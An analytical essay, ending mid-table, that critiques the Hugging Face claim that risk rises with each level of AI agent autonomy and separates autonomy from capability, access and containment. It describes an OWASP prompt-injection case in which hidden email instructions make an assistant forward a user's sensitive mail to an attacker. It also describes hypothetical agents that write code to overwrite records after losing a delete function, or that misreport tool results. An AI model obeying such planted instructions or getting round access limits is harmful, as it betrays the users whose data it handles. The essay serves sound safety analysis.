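# Does Every Increase in an AI Agent's Autonomy Raise the Risk to People?

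## The claim and the systems it is about

AI agents are programs, built on AI models, that plan and take actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, argues that the risks to people increase as a person gives up more control to such a program. For example, an office manager might have a program draft replies to emails, but read each draft and make the final decision to send it. If the manager lets the same program answer emails overnight, the program determines which messages get a reply, what the replies contain and when they go out, and a mistake reaches the recipient before anyone in the office has seen it.

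The authors argue that every increase in autonomy raises the risk to people, but on that basis they recommend only that developers not build fully autonomous agents. They define these as systems able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and find "no clear benefit" in them. They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, have a better balance of benefit and risk, though the balance depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and the kind of human involvement. They would apply the same limit to artificial general intelligence, over which people should always keep some control if anyone builds it.

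### Models, tools and agents

Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. On its own, the model can produce the sentence "your meeting is now on Thursday", but it can't move the meeting. To let the model take actions, a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary software that can search a calendar, send a message or delete a file. The model's output names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as a recipient and a date. A surrounding program reads that output, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as more text. When this process repeats, with each result shaping the next request, the model and its tools can together pursue a goal over many steps.

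Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A context-specific plan is one that nobody wrote in advance for the situation. In a non-deterministic environment, the same action can have different results. An inbox is one example, because a colleague may accept a proposed meeting time, decline it or never answer.

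Few people use the word "agent" so strictly. The Hugging Face survey of products and research found it applied to everything from systems that give one response to one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Bent makes a similar complaint in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, and proposes minimum requirements for calling something an agent. Bent would then describe the systems that qualify along five dimensions: how they interact with their environment, how they learn and adapt, how autonomous they are, how complex their goals are, and how consistent their behaviour is over time. The Hugging Face argument rests almost entirely on just one of these, autonomy.

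The word "agent" is older than language models. In the 1990s, computer scientists were already writing about software agents that would act with autonomy, show some social ability, and balance reacting to events with taking the initiative. In late 2024, companies began to market "AI agents" as the next big advance. These agents were new in that a language model chose their actions.

Philosophers commonly tie agency to intentional action, which they explain through an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have any of these, so they write about "autonomy" and avoid basing claims on "agency". On their scale, a system controls a step when the model's output determines what the program does next. Hugging Face had made the same reservation a few weeks earlier in a blog post, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), writing that describing agents as knowing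 or intending things does not imply that they have minds.

### The five levels

The scale ranks systems by how much the model's output determines what the program does. It is adapted from a blog post about smolagents, Hugging Face's library of ready-made code for building agents. Its five levels run from zero stars to four, each with a line of sample code. The office manager's inbox can illustrate all five.

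The **simple processor** is at the bottom of the scale. The mail program passes a long message to the model and displays the summary that comes back. The developer has fixed every step, so the content of the summary doesn't change what the program does next, and the manager decides what to do about the message. This system is hardly an agent by the paper's definition, since it makes no plan, and it serves as the scale's zero point.

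In a **router**, the model's output determines which path a program takes. For example, the model may label each incoming message as an invoice or a complaint, and the program then forwards invoices to the accounts department and moves complaints to an urgent folder. People wrote both paths, but the system controls when each one runs. If the model mislabels a complaint, the program may forward it to accounts, but cannot send it anywhere the developer did not provide for.

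With a **tool call**, the model's output also determines how a function runs. After each new message, the program prompts the model to choose one action from a short list, such as creating a calendar entry or sending a reply. The output names the function and fills in the day, the recipient and the wording. The developer still determines which functions exist and when the call happens. If the list includes sending a reply, a customer may read wording that nobody in the office chose.

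A **multi-step agent** runs in a loop, so the manager can give it a goal, such as arranging a site visit with three contractors. The model's output determines the first action, which might be checking the calendar, and then another action after each result. The agent might write to one contractor, read the answer, and propose a new date to the other two. The model's output also determines when the job counts as finished. People control which functions exist, but the system controls which of them it uses, when, how and how often.

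The **fully autonomous agent** can add functions of its own. Suppose the contractors send their free dates as spreadsheets, and the developer never supplied a function for reading spreadsheets. A multi-step agent can use only the functions it was given, but a fully autonomous agent can write and run a program that reads the files. It can then write another that searches years of old mail for earlier quotes from the same firms. The paper's table lists only the system as being in control at this level.

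Mitchell and colleagues draw the line here because, they argue, an agent that can create and run new code can also open breaches that its developers never anticipated. At every lower level, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can build in protections such as blocking all communication with outsiders.

The table and the text define the top level slightly differently. In the table, a system reaches it if the model "creates & executes new code". The text adds the condition that the code goes beyond predefined constraints. An agent that writes programs inside an isolated machine, with no connection to anything else, meets the table's description but arguably not the text's. The difference matters in practice because Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* has its own ranking, which puts "code agents" at the top. In these systems, the model acts by writing code and can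 define its own tools or start other agents. By the table's wording alone, a code agent made with Hugging Face's own library would be a fully autonomous agent, which Hugging Face's researchers say nobody should develop. By the text's wording, it would be one only if its code went beyond the predefined constraints.

The documentation also gives the top rating to arrangements in which one agent's work can start another's. Mitchell and colleagues treat these "multiagent systems" as combinations of the systems on their scale rather than as a separate level.

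The five levels describe the program around the model, and the same language model could be used at any level. A developer can turn a summariser into a multi-step agent in an afternoon by adding a loop and a few functions, without changing the model. The scale therefore does not measure capability, meaning how well a system can do a task. It also does not measure how much an agent can access or act on. Hugging Face's blog post lists tools, the number of domains an agent works in and the places where it can act as separate ways in which agents differ. Two multi-step agents can have the same star rating even if one can only read a calendar and the other can also spend from a bank account.

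It also matters who gives up control. The claim about risk refers to the *user*, but the blog post's version of the table refers to the *developer*, who determines the system's functions at most levels and still defines its high-level functions at the top one. The February paper replaced "developer" with "human" throughout and left the human out of the top row. Mitchell and colleagues write that rising levels go with less input from users and less code from developers. This is often true, but one can fall without the other. A developer can build a multi-step agent that stops to ask the user before every message it sends. The agent gets three stars on the scale because it runs in a loop, though the user has given up very little control.

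### How the claim developed

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, on harms from increasingly agentic systems, connected growing autonomy with growing harm before they did. They credit it with pointing out an urgent need to anticipate and deal with such risks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the same paper for the point that as systems become more autonomous, anticipating their harms becomes both more important and harder, particularly because it becomes harder to trace who is accountable for what an AI system has done. These harms can be immediate, such as scams and leaks of private information, or build up slowly, as when people lose skills they no longer practise.

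The claim that we urgently need to anticipate harm is weaker than the claim that harm grows with each step in autonomy. The Hugging Face researchers made the stronger claim, that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy, in a blog post of 13 January 2025, before they had published the analysis behind it. The post also recommends against fully autonomous agents. It covers sixteen values, meaning things people care about that an agent can serve or damage, and lists possible benefits and risks for most of them. However, it does not connect those benefits and risks to the levels of autonomy. For instance, it lists privacy as a value agents can threaten, but does not show whether a multi-step agent threatens it more than a router does.

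The paper of 4 February was an attempt to fill that gap. The authors cut the list to fourteen values, dropping speed and scientific progress and recasting interoperability as flexibility. For each value, they judged what happens as the level of autonomy rises. Sometimes the risk grows, sometimes risks and opportunities grow together, and some risks are present at every level because they come from the underlying model. These judgements are the paper's main addition to the earlier work, along with the use of a graded scale to say which systems people should not build. The authors identified recurring values in industry surveys, case studies, news articles and product descriptions, then reasoned about how more autonomy would affect each one. They did not run agents at different levels and count what went wrong.

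Some of the wording also changed between the January blog post and the February paper. In January the authors wrote that agents able to write and run their own code beyond what the developer allows "will be endowed with the ability to override all human control". The paper says more carefully that such freedom "enables the potential to override human control". The claim about semi-autonomous agents became less cautious. The blog post said their benefits may outweigh their risks, depending on the circumstances, while the paper says, with similar conditions, that they offer a more favourable risk-benefit profile than fully autonomous agents. Because this compares two kinds of system, a semi-autonomous agent could have the better profile and still do more harm than good.

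In March the four authors presented the argument to general readers in an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They revised the paper on 20 October 2025. One abstract circulating for the revision emphasizes the extreme of full autonomy, while other copies carry the February abstract, which includes a general statement about ceding control. This change of emphasis does not withdraw the general claim, but the two claims need different support. Evidence that some lower step in autonomy, perhaps from a router to a tool call, makes people safer would refute the general claim but not necessarily the case against full autonomy.

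When the authors wrote, an agent's work normally began with a request, but that has started to change. One Useful Thing's *agency and agents*, a 2026 commentary, says that until recently a person generally had to decide what work to give an AI system, even once the system could do hours of it, and that this "is no longer always true". Its chief evidence is a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face itself. The five levels don't capture this change because they rank how a system carries out a task, regardless of where the task came from. The authors call acting without a request proactivity, list it separately from autonomy, and illustrate it in the January post with a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys food without the owner's knowledge. That owner at least chose to install the system. When agents take on work that nobody assigned, it is harder to identify a user who ceded control, and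 the people at risk may never have used the agent.

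## The argument, value by value

The four Hugging Face researchers do not number the steps of their argument against fully autonomous agents, but it runs as follows:

1. Each level of autonomy, from simple processor to fully autonomous agent, hands more control from people to the system.
2. The less control people keep, the greater the risk to the things they value.
3. At the top level, no clear benefit makes up for the foreseeable harm.
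4. Developers should therefore forgo fully autonomous agents and prefer semi-autonomous ones.

Each level gives the system more control almost by definition, because that is what the scale ranks. The claim that losing control raises risk needs a separate argument, and the authors spend most of the paper on it. Their recommendation also depends on the judgement about benefits. If each level made an agent slightly riskier and far more useful, a developer could accept that risk always rises and still build the most autonomous agent possible.

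Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* offers twelve arguments for it and rebuts six counterarguments. However, its three-level scheme defines a fully autonomous system more narrowly, as one that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes its own code to carry out a task set by an office manager would count as fully autonomous on the Hugging Face scale but not on this one. The paper's arguments therefore cover only some of the systems that the Hugging Face researchers do not want developers to build.

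### How the authors chose and rated the values

To connect control with risk, the authors first listed what could be at risk. They gathered research, news, marketing and surveys, including one of more than 1,000 business leaders by the software company Tray.ai, and picked out the reasons people kept giving for wanting agents. They settled on the fourteen values for which they found mention of a benefit, a risk or both.

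This procedure made the list depend on what people, including the companies that sold agents, were saying about agents at the time. Consistency is on the list partly because Salesforce and Oracle promote it as a benefit of agents, though the authors knew of no rigorous research on whether agents are consistent. Accountability, one of the concerns in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, has no entry of its own. The authors do not claim their list is complete.

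The paper's three patterns are inherent risk, amplified risk and countervailing relationships. A model can misread a date in an email whether it is writing a summary or arranging a site visit, so that risk is inherent. More autonomy amplifies the risk if the system acts on the misread date and books three contractors for the wrong day. The effect on the manager's time is countervailing, because an agent that arranges visits by itself can save the manager hours, but fixing its mistakes can also take hours.

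A value can carry an inherent risk and also follow one of the other two patterns. The authors give their ratings in the main text and again in an appendix table, which describes each value at all five levels. They also close the analysis with a summary of the risks that they think increase with autonomy. The three versions compare as follows:

| Value | Inherent risk from the model? | Effect of more autonomy, main text | Effect of more autonomy, appendix | In the summary of increasing risks? |
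|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
| Assistiveness | No | Countervailing | Risk may or may not increase | No |
| Consistency | Yes | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | Countervailing | Risk may or may not increase | No |
| Equity | Yes | Countervailing | Risk increases | No |
| Flexibility | No | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
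| Humanlikeness | Yes | Amplified risk | Risk may or may not increase | No |
| Privacy | No | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
| Relevance | No | Countervailing | Risk may or may not increase | No |
| Safety | No | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
| Security | No | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |
| Sustainability | Yes | Countervailing | Risk may or may not increase | No |
| Trust | Yes | Amplified risk | Risk increases | No |
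| Truthfulness | Yes | Amplified risk | Risk increases | Yes |

### Accuracy, privacy, safety and security

The argument depends most on the values that the authors rate as steadily worsening. Four of them show how the appendix describes the climb from the lowest level to the highest:

| Level | Accuracy | Privacy | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Factual errors that people can easily check and correct | Strictly limited access to data | Clear limits, with thorough human oversight | Highly restricted access to systems |
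| Router | Wrong but reversible actions, with a record that helps people correct them | Controlled access to several sources, with full logs | A small range of actions, with contained risks | Several points of access, all under monitoring |
| Tool call | Errors that are easy to see but may take an expert to fix | Unexpected combinations of data from different tools | Combinations of tools that may interact harmfully | Several possible routes of attack |
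| Multi-step agent | Errors that build on each other and become harder to spot | Detailed profiles of users that build up over time | Risks that nobody can predict or prevent | Sophisticated attacks through long chains of actions |
| Fully autonomous agent | Actions in response to fictional scenarios that nobody can check or correct | Unrestricted access to data and sharing of it | Unlimited potential for harmful actions | Possible compromise of the entire system |

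The descriptions in the accuracy column differ in how hard it is for a person to notice and undo a mistake, not in how often the model makes one. Suppose a contractor writes that any day except Thursday would suit, and the model takes this to mean Thursday. If the program only summarises the message, the manager can compare the summary with the original. A router might put the message in the wrong folder, but someone can retrieve it. A multi-step agent might tell two other contractors that Thursday is settled, and their replies confirming the date would then make the mistake look like a fact. A fully autonomous agent could go on to write a program that moves every other booking to fit around the visit.

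The description of tool calls is too optimistic in this case. The authors expect tool errors to produce clear failures and error messages, but Thursday is a valid date, so the calendar would accept the entry without an error. Two of the four authors have since described the problem differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can call real tools with incorrect details or misreport what a tool returned, and that these errors can be plausible and hard to verify. The top of the accuracy column seems too pessimistic. A person can read code an agent has written, and a developer can keep a record of what the code did. Checking may be slow or expensive, but full autonomy as the authors define it doesn't make it impossible.

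The other columns also combine autonomy with factors that can vary independently of it. Privacy worsens at higher levels largely because the system reaches more data. In the safety and security columns, the lower levels come with oversight and monitoring, while the top level has no restrictions. Yet a developer could leave a router without logs, or record every action of a multi-step agent and keep it away from personal data. Part of the difference between levels therefore comes from how well the systems are protected.

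An experiment with 450 people gives some reason to doubt that privacy simply worsens as people hand over decisions to an agent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, asked participants for real personal information, including things they would not want other people in a conversation to know. An agent then wrote messages for them in a group chat about either work or a family trip. One version needed the participant's approval for every message, another sent every message by itself, and a third asked for approval only when a separate model detected something that might be sensitive.

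People whose agent asked for approval only of sensitive messages were less concerned about privacy than people who had to approve every message. They were also better at identifying leaks, even though they made fewer decisions. Concern did not differ significantly between people who approved every message and people who approved none. Withholding all personal information from the agent reduced concern by more than twice as much as switching from approving every message to approving only sensitive ones. These results cover people's concern and their ability to notice leaks, and the number of actual leaks could follow a different pattern.

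The safety column is also hard to reconcile with the recommendation to prefer semi-autonomous agents. A multi-step agent is semi-autonomous, but the authors describe its safety risks as impossible to predict or prevent. In the appendix's entry for trust, they add that its long chains of actions make validation impossible. A developer who took those words literally would build nothing more autonomous than a system that makes tool calls. The authors' preference does have conditions, including the kind of control that people keep, so they may have in mind a multi-step agent with far better supervision than the one in the table, in which case the table doesn't describe the systems they recommend.

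### How misplaced trust lets one harm lead to others

The authors found no writing that explained how agents would improve trust. They argue that developers should make systems that deserve trust, and worry about people trusting systems that don't. In its January 2025 blog post, Hugging Face noted that if a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and 10 of every 100 replies are wrong in its first month. The manager reads every reply and catches nine of the 10 mistakes, so one reaches a customer. Six months later, a better model gets only two of every 100 replies wrong, but the manager has stopped reading them, so both mistakes reach customers. The agent makes a fifth as many mistakes, yet customers receive twice as many wrong replies.

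Harm can then spread from one value to another. A manager who trusts the agent may save time by connecting it to the company's contact list and recordings of phone calls. Nothing has leaked yet, but a fraudster who tricks the agent into sharing information can now get much more of it. The fraudster might use a recording to write to a customer about a real conversation, and the customer may believe the message because it contains details that only the company should know. Misplaced trust in the agent's accuracy has then led to a breach of privacy and a scam. The blog post calls such a sequence a "snowball effect". Humanlike language can make these sequences more likely, since people may trust a system too much when it writes like a colleague.

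This is a good reason to think misplaced trust does more damage when an agent can take more actions before anyone notices a mistake. It is a weaker reason to think every level of autonomy is riskier than the one below, because trust also depends on the user and the system's record. For example, a manager can trust a summariser too much and repeat its mistake to a customer. If the email agent improved until only one reply in 1,000 was wrong, fewer mistakes would reach customers with nobody checking its replies than when the manager read every draft.

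The rating for trust also shouldn't count as separate evidence. The authors explain the growing risk through flexibility, accuracy, consistency, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness, which all have their own ratings. If they are wrong about some of those values, their argument about trust is weaker too.

### Where the ratings conflict

The most important conflict is over the pair of up and down arrows that marks a countervailing relationship. In the main text, the symbol means that greater autonomy creates both risks and opportunities, but in the key to the appendix table, it means that risk may or may not increase with autonomy. The first meaning is compatible with the view that risk always rises with autonomy, because a more autonomous agent could create larger risks and larger opportunities together. Under the second, the risk to a value may not increase at all, so that value can't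 support the view.

By the table's definition, the authors leave the question open for five of their fourteen values (assistiveness, efficiency, humanlikeness, relevance and sustainability). Yet their abstract states without reservation that the more control a user cedes, the more risks to people arise. This could be a claim about overall risk, which might rise even if some of its parts do not. To support that claim, the authors would need a way to weigh one value against another, and they do not provide one.

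Equity and humanlikeness swap categories between the main text and the appendix, so both versions have nine values with increasing risk and five mixed ones, but not the same ones. The difference over equity seems to be more than a slip, because the reasons differ too. In the main text, the authors attribute most of the risk to biases in the underlying model, which are present at every level of autonomy. They add that a highly autonomous agent is more likely to replace a worker, while an agent that makes a workplace fairer might help to retain staff. In the appendix, they don't mention jobs and instead argue that biases compound from one step to the next until the system amplifies them with no possibility of detection.

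The main text gives humanlikeness an upward arrow but doesn't explain why the risk would rise. It argues that even a simple processor can seem uncannily human, so the benefits and risks are present at every level, which supports a constant risk. The appendix does describe changes between levels, but they are mostly changes of kind. A simple processor may seem mechanical, a tool-calling system may make people uneasy because it seems almost human, and a fully autonomous agent may exploit people's trust. Whether the fully autonomous agent poses the larger risk depends on how someone weighs manipulation against discomfort.

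The main text and the appendix differ on whether the lowest level of autonomy carries a risk of inconsistency. The main text treats the risk as inherent, since language models are known to give different answers in similar situations. The appendix describes a simple processor, the lowest level, as completely predictable and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But in the authors' own example, a simple processor just displays what a language model has written. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two summaries of the same email can differ. The authors may mean that the program always follows the same steps, which is true, but that doesn't make its output predictable. Describing the lowest level as free of the problem makes the rise in risk from there look steeper.

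Safety has a more basic difficulty, because its benefits and risks both concern whether people get hurt. For most values, the benefits and risks are different sorts of thing, such as time saved and jobs lost. The authors suggest that robots could save people from injury by defusing bombs or working in dangerous factories. If a robot can do more of a dangerous job without a person nearby, greater autonomy may prevent some injuries while causing others. The effect on safety then depends on which number is larger, but the authors give safety an upward arrow without comparing them. The appendix raises a similar question about the third premise, since it lists benefits at the top level for six values.

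### What the ratings can establish

All of these ratings are the authors' judgements and aren't based on counts of actual harm. The authors give no rule for deciding when one level is worse than another. They also don't describe having several people rate the values independently, which would have shown whether readers of the same material agree. Their main historical example, a nuclear false alarm in 1980, involves a warning system and not an AI agent. They respond to the views that there is no need to distinguish levels of agent and that fully autonomous agents are worth building, but they don't consider the objection that some increases in autonomy might reduce risk.

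In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues still hold that risks grow as agents gain autonomy, but they include the 2025 scale among the accounts that "miss the cognitive demands each shift imposes". A person who approves an agent's actions has to understand the task, keep track of the plan and anticipate what could go wrong. The appendix table assumes that people will do much of this work at the lower levels, where they verify outputs directly or review every step. If they get tired or stop paying attention, those levels are more dangerous than the table suggests, and the difference in risk between them and the higher levels may be smaller.

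*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 paper on agents that manage computer networks and other IT systems, states a similar idea more precisely. It proposes the design rule that autonomy makes failures more severe. When an agent can only give advice, the main damage is wasted time and misleading explanations. Once it can propose or carry out actions, misuse of tools and failed attempts to reverse a change become more serious. The paper presents this rule as qualitative, not as an empirical measurement. It also separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood, which strong checks before an action can reduce. An agent with more autonomy could therefore cause worse failures less often, a possibility left out of the simple claim that risk rises with autonomy.

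A scoring procedure can make such judgements easier to examine. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework with examples from finance, scores each agent separately for autonomy and impact. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm a wrong or manipulated output could cause. An unsupervised agent that only looks up information scores 1 for impact, while one that advises a person making important decisions scores 5, even if that person approves everything it does.

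Because autonomy and impact are scored separately, a critic can accept that an agent is highly autonomous and still argue that it could do little damage. The scores are still judgements. A manager in the business assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate approves it. The two scales also overlap. The example agent with an impact score of 10 can write directly to a trading system without a person's confirmation, and the lack of confirmation already counts towards the autonomy score.

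A 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), instead matches each level of autonomy with its own kind of risk. At the lowest level, people who use AI as a simple tool risk relying on it too much, while in the Hugging Face appendix that risk first appears with multi-step agents. The risks at the second level include targeted manipulation through advertisements and recommendations, and those at the fourth include large-scale job losses. Ranking these levels from safest to most dangerous would first require deciding how much over-reliance is as bad as a lost job.

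The Hugging Face authors can reasonably answer some of this criticism. Their position paper argues for a view and presents their values as a starting point for ethical deliberation. Agents built on language models were new in early 2025, and waiting for reliable statistics on harm could have meant waiting until the harm had happened. Researchers can also test specific ideas from the ratings, such as whether errors become harder to detect when an agent takes more steps. The January blog post had already called for rigorous ways to evaluate agents and suggested that the values could inform them.

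That reply answers the complaint that the paper contains no measurements. It is less helpful against the conflicts between the ratings, which would weaken any argument. The authors also write that their analysis "reveals" that risks increase with autonomy, which is a stronger claim than a starting point would justify. Their analysis gives reasons to expect an increase, some of them good, but doesn't test whether it occurs.

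The authors judge that risk increases with autonomy for seven values in the main text, the appendix and the summary: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness. Both sets of ratings also show increasing risk for trust, but trust depends on those seven values. The ratings for equity and humanlikeness conflict, and the appendix leaves the direction of risk open for assistiveness, efficiency, relevance and sustainability. These judgements support the claim that greater autonomy tends to increase several serious kinds of risk, especially when access also grows and safeguards weaken. They don't establish that total risk rises at every level of autonomy, because the authors never estimate how large each change is or how much each value should count.

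## What counts as an increase in autonomy

Suppose the office manager lets an email agent send messages overnight without approval and connects it to the company's bank account the same week. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the loss could be due to the missing approval, the bank connection or both. The Hugging Face appendix has the same problem, because its higher levels combine greater autonomy with more data and weaker safeguards. To test whether autonomy itself raises risk, researchers need to separate it from those other changes.

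### Autonomy, capability, access and containment

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person's involvement. Capability is how well it can do a task, however closely someone supervises it. Access covers the tools, data, accounts and machines that the agent can reach, and containment means technical limits on what its actions can affect. A developer can change any one of these and leave the other three alone:

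| What changes | Change to the email agent | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It sends replies at once instead of waiting for the manager's approval | Model, mailbox and sending limit |
| Capability | A better model replaces the old one and misreads fewer dates | Approval rule, mailbox and sending limit |
| Access | It can read the company's contracts as well as its mail | Approval rule, model and sending limit |
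| Containment | The mail server stops it from sending more than 20 messages an hour | Approval rule, model and mailbox |

Capability and autonomy often rise together, since people leave better systems alone for longer. But data from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that capability isn't the only cause of greater autonomy. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in a single turn, and the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in a little over three months. If capability alone determined autonomy, Anthropic would have expected a sharp jump with each new model, but the rise was smooth. This suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. Turn length is only a rough sign of autonomy, though, because a longer turn may just mean a longer task.

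*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that two copies of the same model can carry different risks because one may run in an isolated test while the other talks to users and operates tools. Even a model that can only produce text has some influence if people act on what it writes. The paper also distinguishes the freedom a developer gives a system from how reliably the system uses it. An agent that is bad at long tasks can still have permission to attempt them alone.

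Access and containment overlap, since unplugging a machine from the internet changes both. But a developer can limit one without limiting the other. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. By default, AutoGen runs an agent's code in a container, a sealed-off environment within a computer. The container stops the code from directly altering the machine around it, but the code can still reach the internet unless the developer blocks the connection. The container therefore protects the computer, but not necessarily any confidential file that the agent can read.

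### Autonomy as the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, at the University of Washington, define autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. To isolate autonomy, they describe one agent at five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. The user always makes the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

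| User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Direct the whole process |
| Collaborator | The user and agent agree on a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads the research and asks the user for advice and preferences | Pause the agent and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
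| Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action | Choose which actions need approval, and refuse them |
| Observer | The agent plans, researches and writes the whole report | Read its activity logs and switch it off |

On this view, autonomy is a design choice and doesn't follow from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one work alone on a simple task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey by other researchers of agents already in use, draws on the scheme's collaborator level in its criteria for which systems to include.

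Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between autonomy and access with two agents. One has only a calculator but runs large numbers of calculations in the background without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, while the other has more of what the paper calls agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. A wrong total could do harm if someone relied on it, but the calculator agent can't delete a file or send an email. The agent with many tools might do both if its user approved the wrong step. The more autonomous agent therefore isn't necessarily the more dangerous one.

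The scheme needs adjustment before it can test a claim about risk to people. Its "user" can be another AI agent, so a program that waits for a second program's approval could count as less autonomous even if no person sees the request. For the Hugging Face argument, only a person's involvement should count. The levels track who leads the work and what the user can still change, not how often the user and agent communicate. Communication is most frequent at the collaborator level, rather than at the operator level below it.

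The paper's proposed test for assigning a level partly undoes its distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. But if a developer installed a better model and changed nothing else, the agent might succeed with less help and receive a higher level. The test therefore measures capability as well as how the developer designed the agent to involve its user. This confusion is common. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

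### Hard cases for the five-level scale

An agent that writes and runs programs to sort old invoices is fully autonomous by the wording of the Hugging Face table, even if it works on copies of the invoices, on a machine with no connection to anything else. An agent that can't write code but has a function for making payments from the company's bank account is two levels lower in the table, because the model fills in the recipient and the amount, which counts as a tool call. The payment agent could do more harm, since it could empty the account, while the invoice agent could only ruin some copies.

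Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could drain the account. They discuss this example under the value of flexibility, where the risk comes from how many other systems an agent can affect. This is a risk of access, which an agent can have well below the top of the autonomy scale.

Conversely, agents that need different amounts of approval can share a level. A multi-step agent that asks the manager before sending each message gets the same three stars as one that never asks. If the agent that always asks could also write code, but had to ask before running it, it might move to the top level, above the agent that never asks.

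The argument for putting code-writing at the top is that it lets an agent cause breaches its developers didn't foresee. A developer can make a payment function refuse any payment over $200, but people can write guardrails only for actions they have thought of. Suppose a developer protects the company's records by removing the agent's delete function. The agent could still write a program that overwrites every record with a blank page, which would do the same damage. This is a strong argument against relying on a list of forbidden actions.

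The argument is weaker against limits enforced outside the agent's code. If the agent's account can only read the records, the system should refuse any attempt to overwrite them, whatever program the agent writes. To get around this, the agent would need a password for another account or a flaw in the software that enforces the permissions. Such flaws exist, and a more capable model is more likely to find one, so a limit that holds today may fail against next year's agent. The ability to write code therefore makes strong containment more important, but it doesn't make the isolated invoice agent more dangerous than the one with the bank account.

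The boundary between fixed tools and new code is also less clear than the scale suggests. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a tool that is meant to run one specific command but fails to block others. An agent with that tool might be able to do almost anything a code-writing agent can, even though it only calls a function its developer supplied.

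### Separating the causes, or adding them together

OWASP uses "excessive agency" for a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. OWASP identifies three causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has functions its task doesn't require, such as the ability to delete documents when it only has to read them. Excessive permissions means a function has more rights than it needs, as when a tool for reading one user's files logs in through an account that can open everyone's. Excessive autonomy means the system takes a high-impact action without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation. In this report's terms, functionality and permissions are both forms of access.

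OWASP's example of an email assistant shows why the distinction is useful. The assistant only has to summarise incoming mail, but its developer has installed a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message containing hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. The assistant follows the instructions, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

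The developer could prevent this attack by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, giving the assistant a read-only login, or making the user review each message and press "send". Only the review requirement reduces the assistant's autonomy. With a read-only plug-in or login, the assistant could run all night without supervision and still be unable to forward the mail. A limit on how fast it can send messages, which is a form of containment, wouldn't stop the attack but could reduce the damage.

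OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in its August 2026 list of security risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the three causes remain the same. OWASP (2026) says that the new list draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. The higher ranking is some evidence that the combined problem is serious, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from autonomy, because all three causes are ranked under one heading. OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), divides the risks more finely, with separate entries for tool misuse, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution.

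Governments have started to separate these factors too. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations that the risks of an agent's actions depend on the scope of those actions, whether people can reverse them and the agent's level of autonomy. Reversibility would help explain why the payment agent seems so dangerous, since a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

Cihon and colleagues take the opposite approach, combining most of these factors in their assessment of autonomy. They read an agent's code without running it, which makes the assessment cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during a test. They then rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

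| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs code, so can take arbitrary actions |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine |
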